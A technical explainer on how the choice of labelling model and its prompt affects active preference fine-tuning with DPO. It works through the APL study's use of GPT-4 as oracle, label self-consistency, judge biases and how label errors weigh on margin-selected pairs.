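# How the choice of labelling model and its prompt affects the results of active preference fine-tuning

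## Active preference fine-tuning and the role of the oracle

Active preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better, using an algorithm to choose which pairs of answers are judged. Ordinary preference fine-tuning uses pairs with little or no selection. The active version ranks a large pool of unjudged pairs by how much a judgement on each would probably improve the model, then has the judge label as many of the top pairs as the budget allows. The aim is to reach the same quality with fewer labels, or better quality with the same number.

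The oracle is the judge that labels each pair of answers. It can be a person, but in most studies it is either a large language model that receives both answers in a prompt or a reward model trained to give each answer a numerical score. A study that finds active picking better than random picking has usually used only one oracle with one prompt. Another oracle would have labelled some of the pairs differently, and the advantage might have disappeared.

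### From comparisons to a training loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers to it, with a label that marks one answer as preferred. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the other (the loser). For example, the prompt might be a long forum post and the answers two summaries of it. The label carries only one bit, so it does not record how much better the winner is.

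To learn from such bits, one needs an assumption about how they arise. Most work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

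Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the chance.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the pairs with this formula and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. For any given scores, the best solution of the penalised problem has a known form:

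$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model (normally the model before preference training), $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains of the score is the implicit reward,

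$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which measures how much more probable training has made an answer. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters in training, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model that has those parameters. The difference between the implicit rewards of two answers is the implicit reward margin. For a labelled pair, let $m_\theta$ be the margin counted from the winner's side, $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is then

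$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{-m_\theta}\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the labelled pairs. The logarithm is small when the Bradley-Terry formula gives the oracle's choice a high probability, and large when it gives that choice a low one. DPO training pushes the margin up in favour of whichever answer the oracle picked.

For example, suppose $\beta = 0.2$ and the model in training gives answer A twice the probability that the reference model gives it, and answer B half. The implicit rewards are about +0.14 and −0.14, so the margin is 0.28, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 57% chance that the oracle picks A. If the oracle does pick A, the loss on this pair is 0.56. If it picks B, the loss is 0.84, and the training step goes in the opposite direction and is somewhat larger. The oracle affects a training step only by deciding which answer is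 $y_w$.

### The active loop

Plain DPO starts from a finished dataset of labelled pairs. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) put an outer loop around DPO and called the result active preference learning (APL).

1. Draw a large random batch of prompts from a pool.
2. Generate two answers to each prompt with the current version of the model.
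3. Score every pair with an acquisition function, a rule that estimates how useful a label would be.
4. Keep the highest-scoring pairs, usually a small fraction of the batch.
5. Ask the oracle which answer in each of these pairs is better.
6. Add the new preference pairs to the training set and fine-tune the model with DPO.
7. Go back to step 1 until the labelling budget runs out.

Later studies differ in how they train models and generate answers. Muldrew and colleagues restart from the original weights in every round and train on all the labels collected so far, which is slow but helps to isolate the effect of selection. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) continues from the previous round's model. It generates three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 possible pairs, and obtains labels for 50. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) takes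 its answers from a pool of 30 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download). It updates a reward model between rounds and fine-tunes the language model separately on the collected data.

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collecting labels as selection proceeds from an offline variant, which selects a subset of pairs that already have labels. Offline selection saves computation but not labelling.

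The natural control is random selection, which replaces steps 3 and 4 with a uniform draw and changes nothing else. The selection gain is the result with active selection minus the result with random selection at the same number of labels. This measure leaves out the extra time that active selection can take. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that one cycle of querying and updating took about 9 seconds with random selection and 181 seconds with an APL-style rule. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the price of a label, and a cheap oracle weakens the case for active selection.

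### Acquisition functions

APL uses two scores. The entropy of the model on a prompt measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible answers. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so Muldrew and colleagues estimate it from $N$ sampled ones:

$$H(y \mid x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y^{(n)} \mid x)$$

A high value means the model is unsure what to write for that prompt. It does not show whether the model ranks two particular answers the way the oracle would.

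The other score is the size of the implicit reward margin, $|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)|$, and APL picks the pairs where it is largest. Active learning more often selects uncertain cases. The reasoning here is that some of the model's strong preferences will be wrong, and that correcting a confident mistake changes the model a lot. But the score is an absolute value computed before any label exists, so only the oracle's label can distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct preference. In the first round, the model is still identical to its reference, so every margin is zero and the score cannot rank the pairs. A hybrid version shortlists prompts by entropy, generates pairs for those prompts, and then ranks the pairs by margin.

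Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select in the opposite direction. They keep the pairs with the smallest margins, arguing that a label is most informative when the predicted chance of either response winning is near 50%. Training on a tenth of the data selected this way beat training on the full dataset in just over two thirds of their comparisons. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports instead that pairs with small reward margins perform poorly and well-separated pairs do better. Qi and colleagues' method conflicts with APL less than it appears to, because they work on pairs that already have labels and rank them by the signed gap, winner minus loser. A pair that their scoring model gets confidently wrong has a large negative gap, so it is among the first selected. APL is also meant to select such pairs, but it has to choose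 them before they are labelled.

Many rules use criteria beyond entropy and margin. ActiveDPO computes the gradient that each pair would produce (the direction in which it would move the parameters) and gives priority to pairs whose gradients differ from those of pairs already chosen. Kveton and colleagues use D-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing the measurements that estimate a set of parameters most precisely. An overview in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) also lists rules that combine a preference model's uncertainty with variety among prompts, and a rule called APO that selects uncertain contexts. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a small estimator of the oracle's replies and look for pairs on which its predictions differ from the current model's.

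The oracle also influences which pairs APL and ActiveDPO select, though less explicitly than in that last design. From the second round on, their acquisition functions score pairs with a model that has already been trained on the oracle's labels. Changing the oracle therefore changes the answers the loop generates and the pairs it selects one round later. To find out what an active run would have done under another oracle, researchers have to run the loop again, because relabelling the saved pairs doesn't reproduce these changes.

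### Where a model stands in for people

A study of active preference fine-tuning uses model judgements in both training and evaluation. The oracle supplies the training labels. After training, an evaluation judge compares the fine-tuned model's answers with reference answers, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model wins.

Often the same model labels the training pairs and evaluates the results. Muldrew and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4 for both. Lin and colleagues label every new pair in a dataset with one reward model, then report the average score that model gives the final answers. Oh and colleagues try several judges, from a small reward model to the GPT-5 family, and measure each run's win rate with the judge that labelled its pairs. In all of these designs, changing the oracle changes both the training labels and the evaluation. Melikidze and colleagues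 separate the two more, using a language model to label the pairs but drawing their results mainly from public benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and instruction following.

People fill neither position, for practical reasons. The loop produces new answers in every round, so no existing dataset contains labels for them, and human annotators would have to stand by between rounds for every selection rule, dataset and random seed. Human labels are also expensive. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts crowdworker comparisons at about $300 per thousand and its simulated evaluator at $12. The evaluations in the first APL study alone come to roughly 295,000 comparisons (two datasets, four selection settings, nine seeds, four checkpoints, 1,024 test prompts each), which would cost nearly $90,000 at the crowdworker price, excluding training labels.

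The usual defence of replacing people with model judges is that the models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Rafailov and colleagues checked this for GPT-4 on forum-post summaries, comparing their DPO model with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 matched human choices 70% of the time with a simple prompt and 67% with a prompt that also asked for concision, while two people matched each other 65% of the time. But DPO's win rate over PPO was 47% under the simple prompt and 54% under the other, against 58% according to people. The wording of the prompt changed which method won, and the prompt with slightly lower agreement came closer to the human result. The comparison rests on 272 human responses, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, agreement on individual pairs was a poor guide to the outcome of the comparison.

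### Three meanings of "robust"

A claim that results are robust to the choice of oracle can therefore mean quite different things.

*Label stability* means that another oracle, or the same oracle with another prompt, gives the same labels to the same pairs. Testing it takes little compute because it requires no training. *Gain stability* means that the selection gain keeps its sign and roughly its size when someone reruns the whole comparison with another oracle. *Ranking stability* means that the selection methods still rank in the same order, so the advice on which one to use stays the same.

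None of these guarantees the others, as an invented example shows. A single round has 3,000 candidate pairs, and each selection method can choose 100 of them for labelling. All win rates are percentages, measured with the same fixed evaluation judge.

| Oracle | Random | Entropy | Margin | Gain of margin over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 62 | 66 | +6 |
| B | 55 | 57 | 61 | +6 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 58 | −2 |
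| D | 60 | 65 | 63 | +3 |

Oracle B contradicts oracle A on 600 of the 3,000 pairs in the pool, or a fifth. The disagreements are spread evenly, so each method receives about 20 changed labels and each trained model loses five points. The gain from active selection is therefore unchanged.

Oracle C contradicts A on 60 pairs, or 2%, so a random batch of 100 contains about two of them. Suppose that 40 of the 60 have very large margins, perhaps because one answer is much longer than the other and the two oracles treat length differently. The margin rule then selects all 40, which changes 40 of the 100 labels in its batch, and it performs worse than random selection. A researcher who had compared A and C on a random sample of pairs beforehand would have found 98% agreement and no sign of a problem.

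With oracle D both active methods still beat random, so the gain keeps its sign, but entropy is now the better of the two.

Something like the first two cases has happened with real data, though in comparisons of training methods rather than selection rules. Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated annotators that matched the human majority on only 65% of pairs, but the simulation's ranking of systems correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. They also tried a single GPT-4 prompt that agreed with people more often than the pool did. With this prompt, a method that generates 1,024 answers and keeps the best-scoring one looked much better than PPO, although human judges had ranked PPO higher.

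Published rankings of selection methods already conflict. ActiveDPO performs best in its own study, but in the experiments of Vu and colleagues it does worse than random selection in several settings. On one safety dataset, with a 9-billion-parameter model, its average reward was 8.56, against 9.37 for random selection. Melikidze and colleagues found that two rules that select for a large predicted gap in quality raised the mean benchmark score by 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.05 for random selection and about 0.02 for three established rules from the literature on bandit problems.

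These reversals should not be attributed to the oracle, because the studies also differ in the trained model, the data and the number of objectives, and some of those differences are enough to cause a reversal by themselves. In the ActiveDPO experiments, the rule from APL did well on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, but worse than random on Meta's Llama-2-7B, even though the same reward model supplied the labels for both on any given dataset. Isolating the oracle's effect requires runs that change only the oracle.

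## The first APL study and its choice of GPT-4

Muldrew and colleagues presented APL at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They explained why they chose GPT-4 as the oracle and gave its prompts and exact version, so other researchers can examine the choice closely. They supported the choice with a small test that used two labels for each of 50 pairs.

### Two tasks and their win rates

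In one task, a model receives the first 8 to 16 tokens (words or parts of words) of a film review from the IMDB collection and has to continue it as a positive review. Muldrew and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with some further training on IMDB. The other task, TLDR, is to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. For this they used an 805-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open-weight models.

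In each round they drew 4,000 prompts for IMDB or 2,048 for TLDR and had GPT-4 label the 128 pairs that the acquisition function ranked highest. They ran every selection rule with nine random seeds and measured win rates on 1,024 held-out prompts. On IMDB the fine-tuned model was compared with the model it started from, so a win rate of 0.5 means no progress. On TLDR it was compared with summaries written by people, and 0.5 means that GPT-4 chose the model's summaries and the human ones equally often.

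The table compares random selection with the margin rule. The ± values are standard errors, and those in the last column can be calculated from those in the other two if the runs are independent.

| Task | Labels | Random | Margin | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 0.67 ± 0.012 | 0.68 ± 0.003 | 1 ± 1.2 |
| IMDB | 256 | 0.76 ± 0.008 | 0.82 ± 0.005 | 6 ± 0.9 |
| IMDB | 512 | 0.84 ± 0.004 | 0.87 ± 0.007 | 3 ± 0.8 |
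| IMDB | 768 | 0.88 ± 0.004 | 0.90 ± 0.004 | 2 ± 0.6 |
| TLDR | 128 | 0.51 ± 0.008 | 0.52 ± 0.012 | 1 ± 1.4 |
| TLDR | 256 | 0.55 ± 0.010 | 0.56 ± 0.012 | 1 ± 1.6 |
| TLDR | 384 | 0.55 ± 0.009 | 0.58 ± 0.010 | 3 ± 1.3 |
| TLDR | 512 | 0.56 ± 0.012 | 0.60 ± 0.009 | 4 ± 1.5 |

The rows for 128 labels indicate the amount of noise, since the margin rule cannot yet rank the pairs in the first round. After that round, the IMDB gains are well above zero. The final TLDR gain is a little under three standard errors, which is decent evidence but much weaker than that for IMDB. Rounding in the published win rates could also change any of these gains by up to one percentage point.

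Selecting by margin also achieved similar or better results with fewer labels. On IMDB, 512 labels chosen by margin did almost as well as 768 chosen at random. On TLDR, 384 chosen by margin did better than 512 chosen at random. Entropy alone hardly helped. The hybrid rule reached the highest IMDB result, 0.92 at 768 labels, but had no consistent advantage on TLDR. Muldrew and colleagues recommend the simpler margin rule.

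All nine seeds used the same oracle and prompt, so the standard errors don't include variation from the choice of oracle. Running 90 seeds would have made the standard errors smaller, but they still wouldn't include this variation.

The explanation for the gain also depends on the oracle. Muldrew and colleagues sorted the selected pairs by the probability that the model's implicit rewards gave to GPT-4's choice. Random selection produced a fairly even spread, whereas the margin rule picked many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong, meaning that it strongly favoured the answer GPT-4 rejected. If GPT-4 mislabelled a pair that the model had ranked correctly, that pair would look the same as a useful correction.

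### How GPT-4 became the oracle

With human labelling ruled out as impractical, Muldrew and colleagues had to decide whether OpenAI's models were good enough and, if so, which one to use. To answer the first question, they relied mainly on the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

That study provides only part of the evidence APL needed. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on TLDR summaries. For IMDB they used a trained sentiment classifier as the ground truth, so their results don't show whether GPT-4 and people agree about film reviews. They also used an earlier version of GPT-4 than APL did, and a slightly different prompt. Agreement depended on how much the answers differed in quality. With the prompt that asked for concision, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons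 when one side's summaries were much worse, but on only 67% when DPO was compared with PPO at its best setting. APL draws both answers from the same model at the same setting, so its comparisons are probably closer to the harder case.

To choose a labelling model, Muldrew and colleagues took 50 prompts with pairs of answers from an older dataset of human preferences and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label each pair twice. GPT-4 gave the same label both times on more than 90% of the pairs and GPT-3.5 on about 60%, across a range of sampling temperatures (the temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is). The team chose GPT-4 although it was more expensive and slower, and ran fewer evaluations to pay for it. In the main experiments they used a temperature of 0.05, close to the least random setting.

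Under both prompts, GPT-4 writes one sentence comparing the two answers, then gives only the letter A or B on a new line. It has to choose even if neither answer is very good, so it cannot report a tie. For IMDB, the better review is the one with the most positive sentiment, which should also be grammatical, consistent and free of repetition. The prompt doesn't weight these criteria, so GPT-4 has to decide how much repetition to accept in a more positive review. For TLDR, the better summary covers the most important points and leaves out irrelevant details.

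The TLDR prompt is an edited version of the concise prompt from Rafailov and colleagues, who had asked for concision because GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Muldrew and colleagues kept the instruction about irrelevant details but dropped a final sentence asking for precise and concise summaries. They did not test whether the edit brought back some of the preference for length. In both TLDR judgements they print as examples, GPT-4's output praises the winner for being more detailed, but two examples are too few to show whether the edit had this effect.

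They also randomised which answer appeared as A, because language models often favour one position. Randomising stops this bias from consistently helping one side, but it doesn't correct individual labels. If position alone decides the label on 20% of pairs, half of those labels will be wrong by chance, or 10% of all labels. In evaluation, the same bias would pull win rates towards 0.5, so a true win rate of 0.60 would be measured as 0.58, and every measured selection gain would shrink by a fifth.

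### What 50 pairs can show

Self-consistency is the share of pairs on which an oracle repeats its own label. Muldrew and colleagues report only "over 90%" for GPT-4 and "about 60%" for GPT-3.5. If the counts were 45 and 30 out of 50, the 95% Wilson intervals, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, would be 0.79 to 0.96 and 0.46 to 0.72. The intervals don't overlap, so with those counts the test was large enough to show that GPT-4 repeated itself more often.

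The test was too small to show much else. An oracle that flips a fair coin on every call matches itself half the time, and would reach 30 matches or more in about one test out of ten, so the test can't rule out that GPT-3.5 was answering at random. The interval for GPT-4's self-consistency is also wide, running from 0.79 to 0.96, and the two ends would mean very different amounts of label noise. With 450 matches in 500 pairs, the interval would narrow to 0.87 to 0.92. A researcher choosing between two good oracles needs a sample of about that size, because telling 90% from 95% with reasonable reliability takes roughly 430 pairs for each oracle if the samples are separate.

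The 50 pairs in the self-consistency test came from another dataset, so the test did not cover answers from the models in training or pairs picked by the margin rule. Muldrew and colleagues also do not say whether the two calls on a pair showed the answers in the same order. An oracle that always picks the first answer has a self-consistency of 100% if the order stays fixed and 50% if each call randomises it. GPT-3.5's 60% could therefore come from erratic choices or from a strong position bias, which need different fixes.

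### From self-consistency to the stability of one label

Training uses one label per pair, so the useful quantity is how often a single call gives the oracle's usual answer. Self-consistency understates this, because a mismatch needs only one of the two calls to go astray. Assume that the calls are independent and that on every pair the oracle gives its usual label with the same probability $q$, which is at least 0.5. Two calls match if both give the usual label or both give the other one, so the self-consistency $s$ is

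$$s = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Rearranging gives $2s - 1 = (2q-1)^2$, and therefore

$$q = 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{2s-1}.$$

This gives $q \approx 0.95$ for GPT-4 ($s = 0.9$) and $q \approx 0.72$ for GPT-3.5 ($s = 0.6$). In a batch of 128 labels, GPT-4 would depart from its usual answer about 7 times and GPT-3.5 about 35 times. Applying the formula to the Wilson intervals gives a range for $q$ of 0.88 to 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.50 to 0.83 for GPT-3.5.

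The weak assumption is that all pairs are equally stable. If $q$ varies between pairs, the formula gives the highest average stability that fits the data. The lowest is $s$ itself, which occurs when the label for each pair is either always the same or completely random. For example, an oracle that always gives the same label on 80% of pairs and labels the other 20% at random also has a self-consistency of 0.9, but its average stability is 0.90 rather than the 0.95 from the formula.

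Recent measurements look more like this second pattern. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, with the order randomised. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their question. The median question had a rate of only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but for each model 8 of the 29 questions were above 20%. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. The pairs were deliberately close in quality and the main runs used a temperature of 1, so the average is probably higher than in an ordinary labelling run. The variation between questions matters more here than the average, because a selection rule could pick mostly stable pairs or mostly unstable ones.

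The pattern also determines whether repeated calls would make a cheap oracle's labels more consistent. If GPT-3.5 gave its usual label with probability 0.72 on every pair, a majority vote over five calls would return that label 87% of the time. If instead it always gave the same label on 20% of pairs and labelled the rest at random, its self-consistency would still be 0.6, but voting would barely help. Distinguishing these cases takes many calls on the same pairs, not just two. In the data from Yagubyan, a majority vote needed 11 calls on average to match the 50-call result with 95% probability.

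### Consistent and wrong

Low self-consistency is good evidence that an oracle's labels are unreliable. Under the equal-stability assumption, an oracle with a self-consistency of 0.6 can label at most 72% of pairs correctly, even if its usual answer is always right. High self-consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. An oracle that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent, but it is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. Extra calls don't correct this kind of error, because each call repeats it.

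Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found models that come close to this. They tested 21 language models as judges of paired answers and measured repeatability for 16 of them. The most repeatable was Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 50% of the time. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, its agreement with the right label was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at about 0.98, but scored 0.84 on the same benchmark. Both models were highly repeatable, so a researcher could not have used repeatability to decide between them.

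Choosing a model for its consistency can even favour the worse candidate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open-weight models score 300 answers three times each on a 100-point scale. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B on 92%. But LLaMA's scores were 28 points away from the average human rating, against 19 for Qwen's. This is a small study of weak models that score answers one at a time, so it doesn't show how often this happens among serious candidates for an oracle.

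The 50-pair test was a good reason to reject GPT-3.5 with that prompt. The evidence for trusting GPT-4's labels came from the human study, which covered one of the two tasks.

### What the study held fixed

Muldrew and colleagues varied the selection rule, the task and the seed, but used GPT-4 as the only oracle, with one prompt per task. GPT-4 was also the evaluation judge, so the win rates in their table measure how well a model learned to produce outputs that GPT-4 prefers. They showed that margin selection speeds up learning from GPT-4's labels, as measured by GPT-4's judgments. Oh and colleagues later tested an APL-style rule with newer models and several judges, and found little or no benefit.

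The main obstacle to trying more oracles was cost. Muldrew and colleagues write that the price of GPT-4 limited how often they could evaluate, and they chose to run more seeds and evaluate fewer checkpoints. Most of the budget still went on evaluation. The four selection rules needed about 46,000 training labels in total, less than a sixth of the number of evaluation comparisons. A limited check with a second oracle, repeating only random and margin selection on TLDR with nine seeds and one evaluation at the end, would have added about 28,000 calls, an increase of only 8%. It would also have needed 18 training runs on top of the original 72.

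Muldrew and colleagues also left work on the prompt for later. GPT-3.5 had failed with a prompt that nobody had adapted to it, and they suggested that better prompts might make smaller, cheaper models usable as oracles, which would make more extensive experiments affordable.

Nobody can now add the missing comparison to the original setup, because its oracle, gpt-4-1106-preview, has been shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown date as 26 March 2026, the same as for the version in the human study. Any repeat of the APL experiments has to use a different oracle, which could explain any difference in results.

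## How a wrong label acts on actively selected pairs

An oracle with a 10% error rate can do more damage under active selection than under random selection, even with the same number of wrong labels. This is because DPO gives some labels more influence than others, and APL's margin rule picks the pairs on which that influence is most unequal. The argument comes from the gradient of the loss, and there is little direct experimental evidence for it, because researchers have mostly flipped labels in ordinary preference training or in active learning for models that don't generate text.

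### The weight of a single label

For one labelled pair the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin counted from the winner's side. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m, \qquad \sigma(-m) = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big).$$

The sigmoid factor $\sigma(-m)$, called the weight of the pair, sets how strongly a training step raises the margin $m$. Let $M$ be the absolute margin before labelling, which the margin rule uses to rank pairs. If the oracle picks the answer that the model already favours, $m = M$ and the weight is $\sigma(-M)$. If it picks the other answer, $m = -M$ and the weight is $\sigma(M)$.

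| Margin $M$ | Weight if the oracle agrees with the model | Weight if it disagrees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

Muldrew and colleagues use this gradient to justify their rule. They argue that the model is often wrong early in training, so pairs with large margins tend to produce large updates. But at margin 2, a mistaken label on a pair the model ranks correctly gets the same gradient weight, 0.88, as a valid correction.

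Flipping a label changes the push on a pair by a total of 1, whatever the margin. At margin 2, the flip replaces a push of 0.12 in one direction with a push of 0.88 in the other. At margin 0.2, it replaces a push of 0.45 with an opposite push of 0.55. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) bases a defence on this property. For a model whose scores are linear in fixed features of the answers, a flip changes the gradient by $\beta$ times the distance between the two answers' features, so one can compute the change without knowing which answer won. The simplest version of the defence discards the pairs for which this change is largest. In such a model a large margin requires a large feature distance, so the defence tends to discard the kind of pair that the margin rule selects.

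The margin changes how much useful signal the correct labels around a wrong one provide. A correct label on a pair that the model already ranks correctly contributes 0.45 at margin 0.2 but only 0.12 at margin 2.

### A worked batch

In a hypothetical example, the oracle labels two batches of 200 pairs and mislabels 10% of each batch at random. In the first batch, every margin is 2 and the model ranks 80% of the pairs correctly. In the second, every margin is 0.2 and the model ranks 55% correctly.

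| Model's ranking | Oracle's label | Pairs at margin 2 | Total weight | Pairs at margin 0.2 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 144 | 17.2 | 99 | 44.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 16 | 14.1 | 11 | 6.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 36 | 31.7 | 81 | 44.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0.5 | 9 | 4.1 |
| All pairs | | 200 | 63.4 | 200 | 99.2 |

Each batch contains 20 wrong labels. At margin 2, they account for 14.6 of the 63.4 units of weight, or 23%. At margin 0.2, they account for 10.1 of 99.2 units, or 10%, which is the same as the error rate.

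A 10% error rate may be optimistic. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published rates at which labels conflict with a reference judgement, most of them between 20% and 40%. The rate for AI-generated labels on TLDR summaries is 22%. If that 22% were all random error, wrong labels would account for 43% of the weight at margin 2 and 22% at margin 0.2.

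The direction of the damage matters too. Count a push towards the model's current favourite as positive, and let $A$ be the share of pairs on which the oracle agrees with the model. The average push is then

$$A\,\sigma(-M) - (1-A)\,\sigma(M) = A - \sigma(M).$$

With perfect labels at margin 2, $A$ is 0.80 and the average push is −0.08. The model is overconfident, so training reduces its margins. With 10% errors, $A$ falls to 0.74 and the push becomes −0.14, so training shrinks these large margins almost twice as fast as it should. At margin 0.2, the same error rate moves the push only from 0.00 to −0.01, because label flips on correctly ranked pairs and on wrongly ranked pairs nearly cancel.

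The problem grows as the model improves, because a larger share of the oracle's disagreements with it are wrong labels. In the margin-2 batch, the oracle disagrees with the model on 52 pairs and is wrong on 16 of them (31%). Once the model ranks 90% of the selected pairs correctly, matching the oracle's accuracy, the oracle is wrong in half of their disagreements. Muldrew and colleagues' argument about early training therefore doesn't apply to later rounds. Disagreements are also a good place to spend money on second opinions, since the 52 in this batch include 16 of the 20 wrong labels.

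The example assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled, that all margins in a batch are the same, and that all pairs have gradients of the same length before weighting. The 80% and 55% are illustrative, not measurements. The calculation covers only one step, taken by the model that produced the margins. ActiveDPO comes close to this because it keeps its model between rounds. APL restarts its model every round, so each label begins with a weight of 0.5, and the inequality appears later in the round, once the model has relearned its preferences from the other labels. If training continues long enough to fit a wrong label, that label's weight shrinks, but by then the model has learned the mistake.

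### Large margins and easy pairs

However, an oracle rarely misjudges a pair in which one answer is much better, so a rule that selects such pairs could lower the error rate. To bring the weight of wrong labels at margin 2 down to the 10% found at margin 0.2, the error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4%. If the oracle's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the true scores of the two answers would have to differ by about 3.2 instead of 2.2.

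Gao and colleagues tested how much easy pairs help. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO, using an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and as the basis for three artificial oracles. The first oracle flipped labels uniformly at random. The second chose each answer with a probability that depended on the score gap, and the third added random noise to each score before comparing them, so both made most of their errors on close pairs. For these two oracles, keeping only pairs with a large score gap lowered the error rate and improved the trained model, even when filtering removed more than half of the data. Filtering didn't help against uniform flips, and very strict filtering hurt in every case because too little data remained. The filter used the ground-truth scores themselves, which are unavailable in a real run.

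APL doesn't have access to the true quality gap between two answers either. It uses the implicit margin, which depends on what the model has learned. The two measures should converge if the model learns the right preferences from enough data, but they can differ widely in an active run with a few hundred labels. For example, a model that has learned to favour long summaries will give a large margin to a long and a short summary of equal quality, and the oracle's label on that pair may be close to random.

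Length can also inflate margins because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. With $\beta = 0.2$, a margin of 2 corresponds to a total difference of 10 in log-probability ratios. If the two answers have 50 tokens each, that is an average shift of only 0.1 per token, so long answers can reach large margins through many small changes that have little to do with quality. The argument about easy pairs applies more directly to the rules for which Melikidze and colleagues reported the largest gains, which select pairs by predicted quality gap rather than by margin.

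Labelling errors are rarer on pairs with a large true quality gap, but each one does more harm because it makes a much worse answer the preferred one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the quality of the preferred answers has a dominant effect on DPO, while the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. For a Bradley-Terry oracle and a score gap of $g$, the average quality lost per label is $g\,\sigma(-g)$, which peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and falls to half its peak at a gap of 3. By this measure very easy pairs are the safest, apart from near-ties, whose labels have little effect whether right or wrong. It is unsettled whether very easy pairs are also the most useful. The paper cites two studies in which larger gaps improved DPO and two in which moderate gaps worked better.

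Rules that select pairs with small margins have the reverse trade-off. The labels on these pairs have nearly equal weights, but the pairs may be harder to judge. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) notes that the highly uncertain examples active learning tends to select typically have noisier labels.

### Random errors and systematic bias

The errors discussed so far have been random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models one source of such errors, an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest.

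With enough data, random labelling errors mostly shrink the margin that DPO learns between two answers. Suppose answer A is better than answer B and the oracle reports this correctly 90% of the time. The loss is then lowest at a margin of $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ in favour of A, whereas perfect labels would push the margin up without limit. A still ranks above B, and the ranking reverses only if the error rate exceeds 50%.

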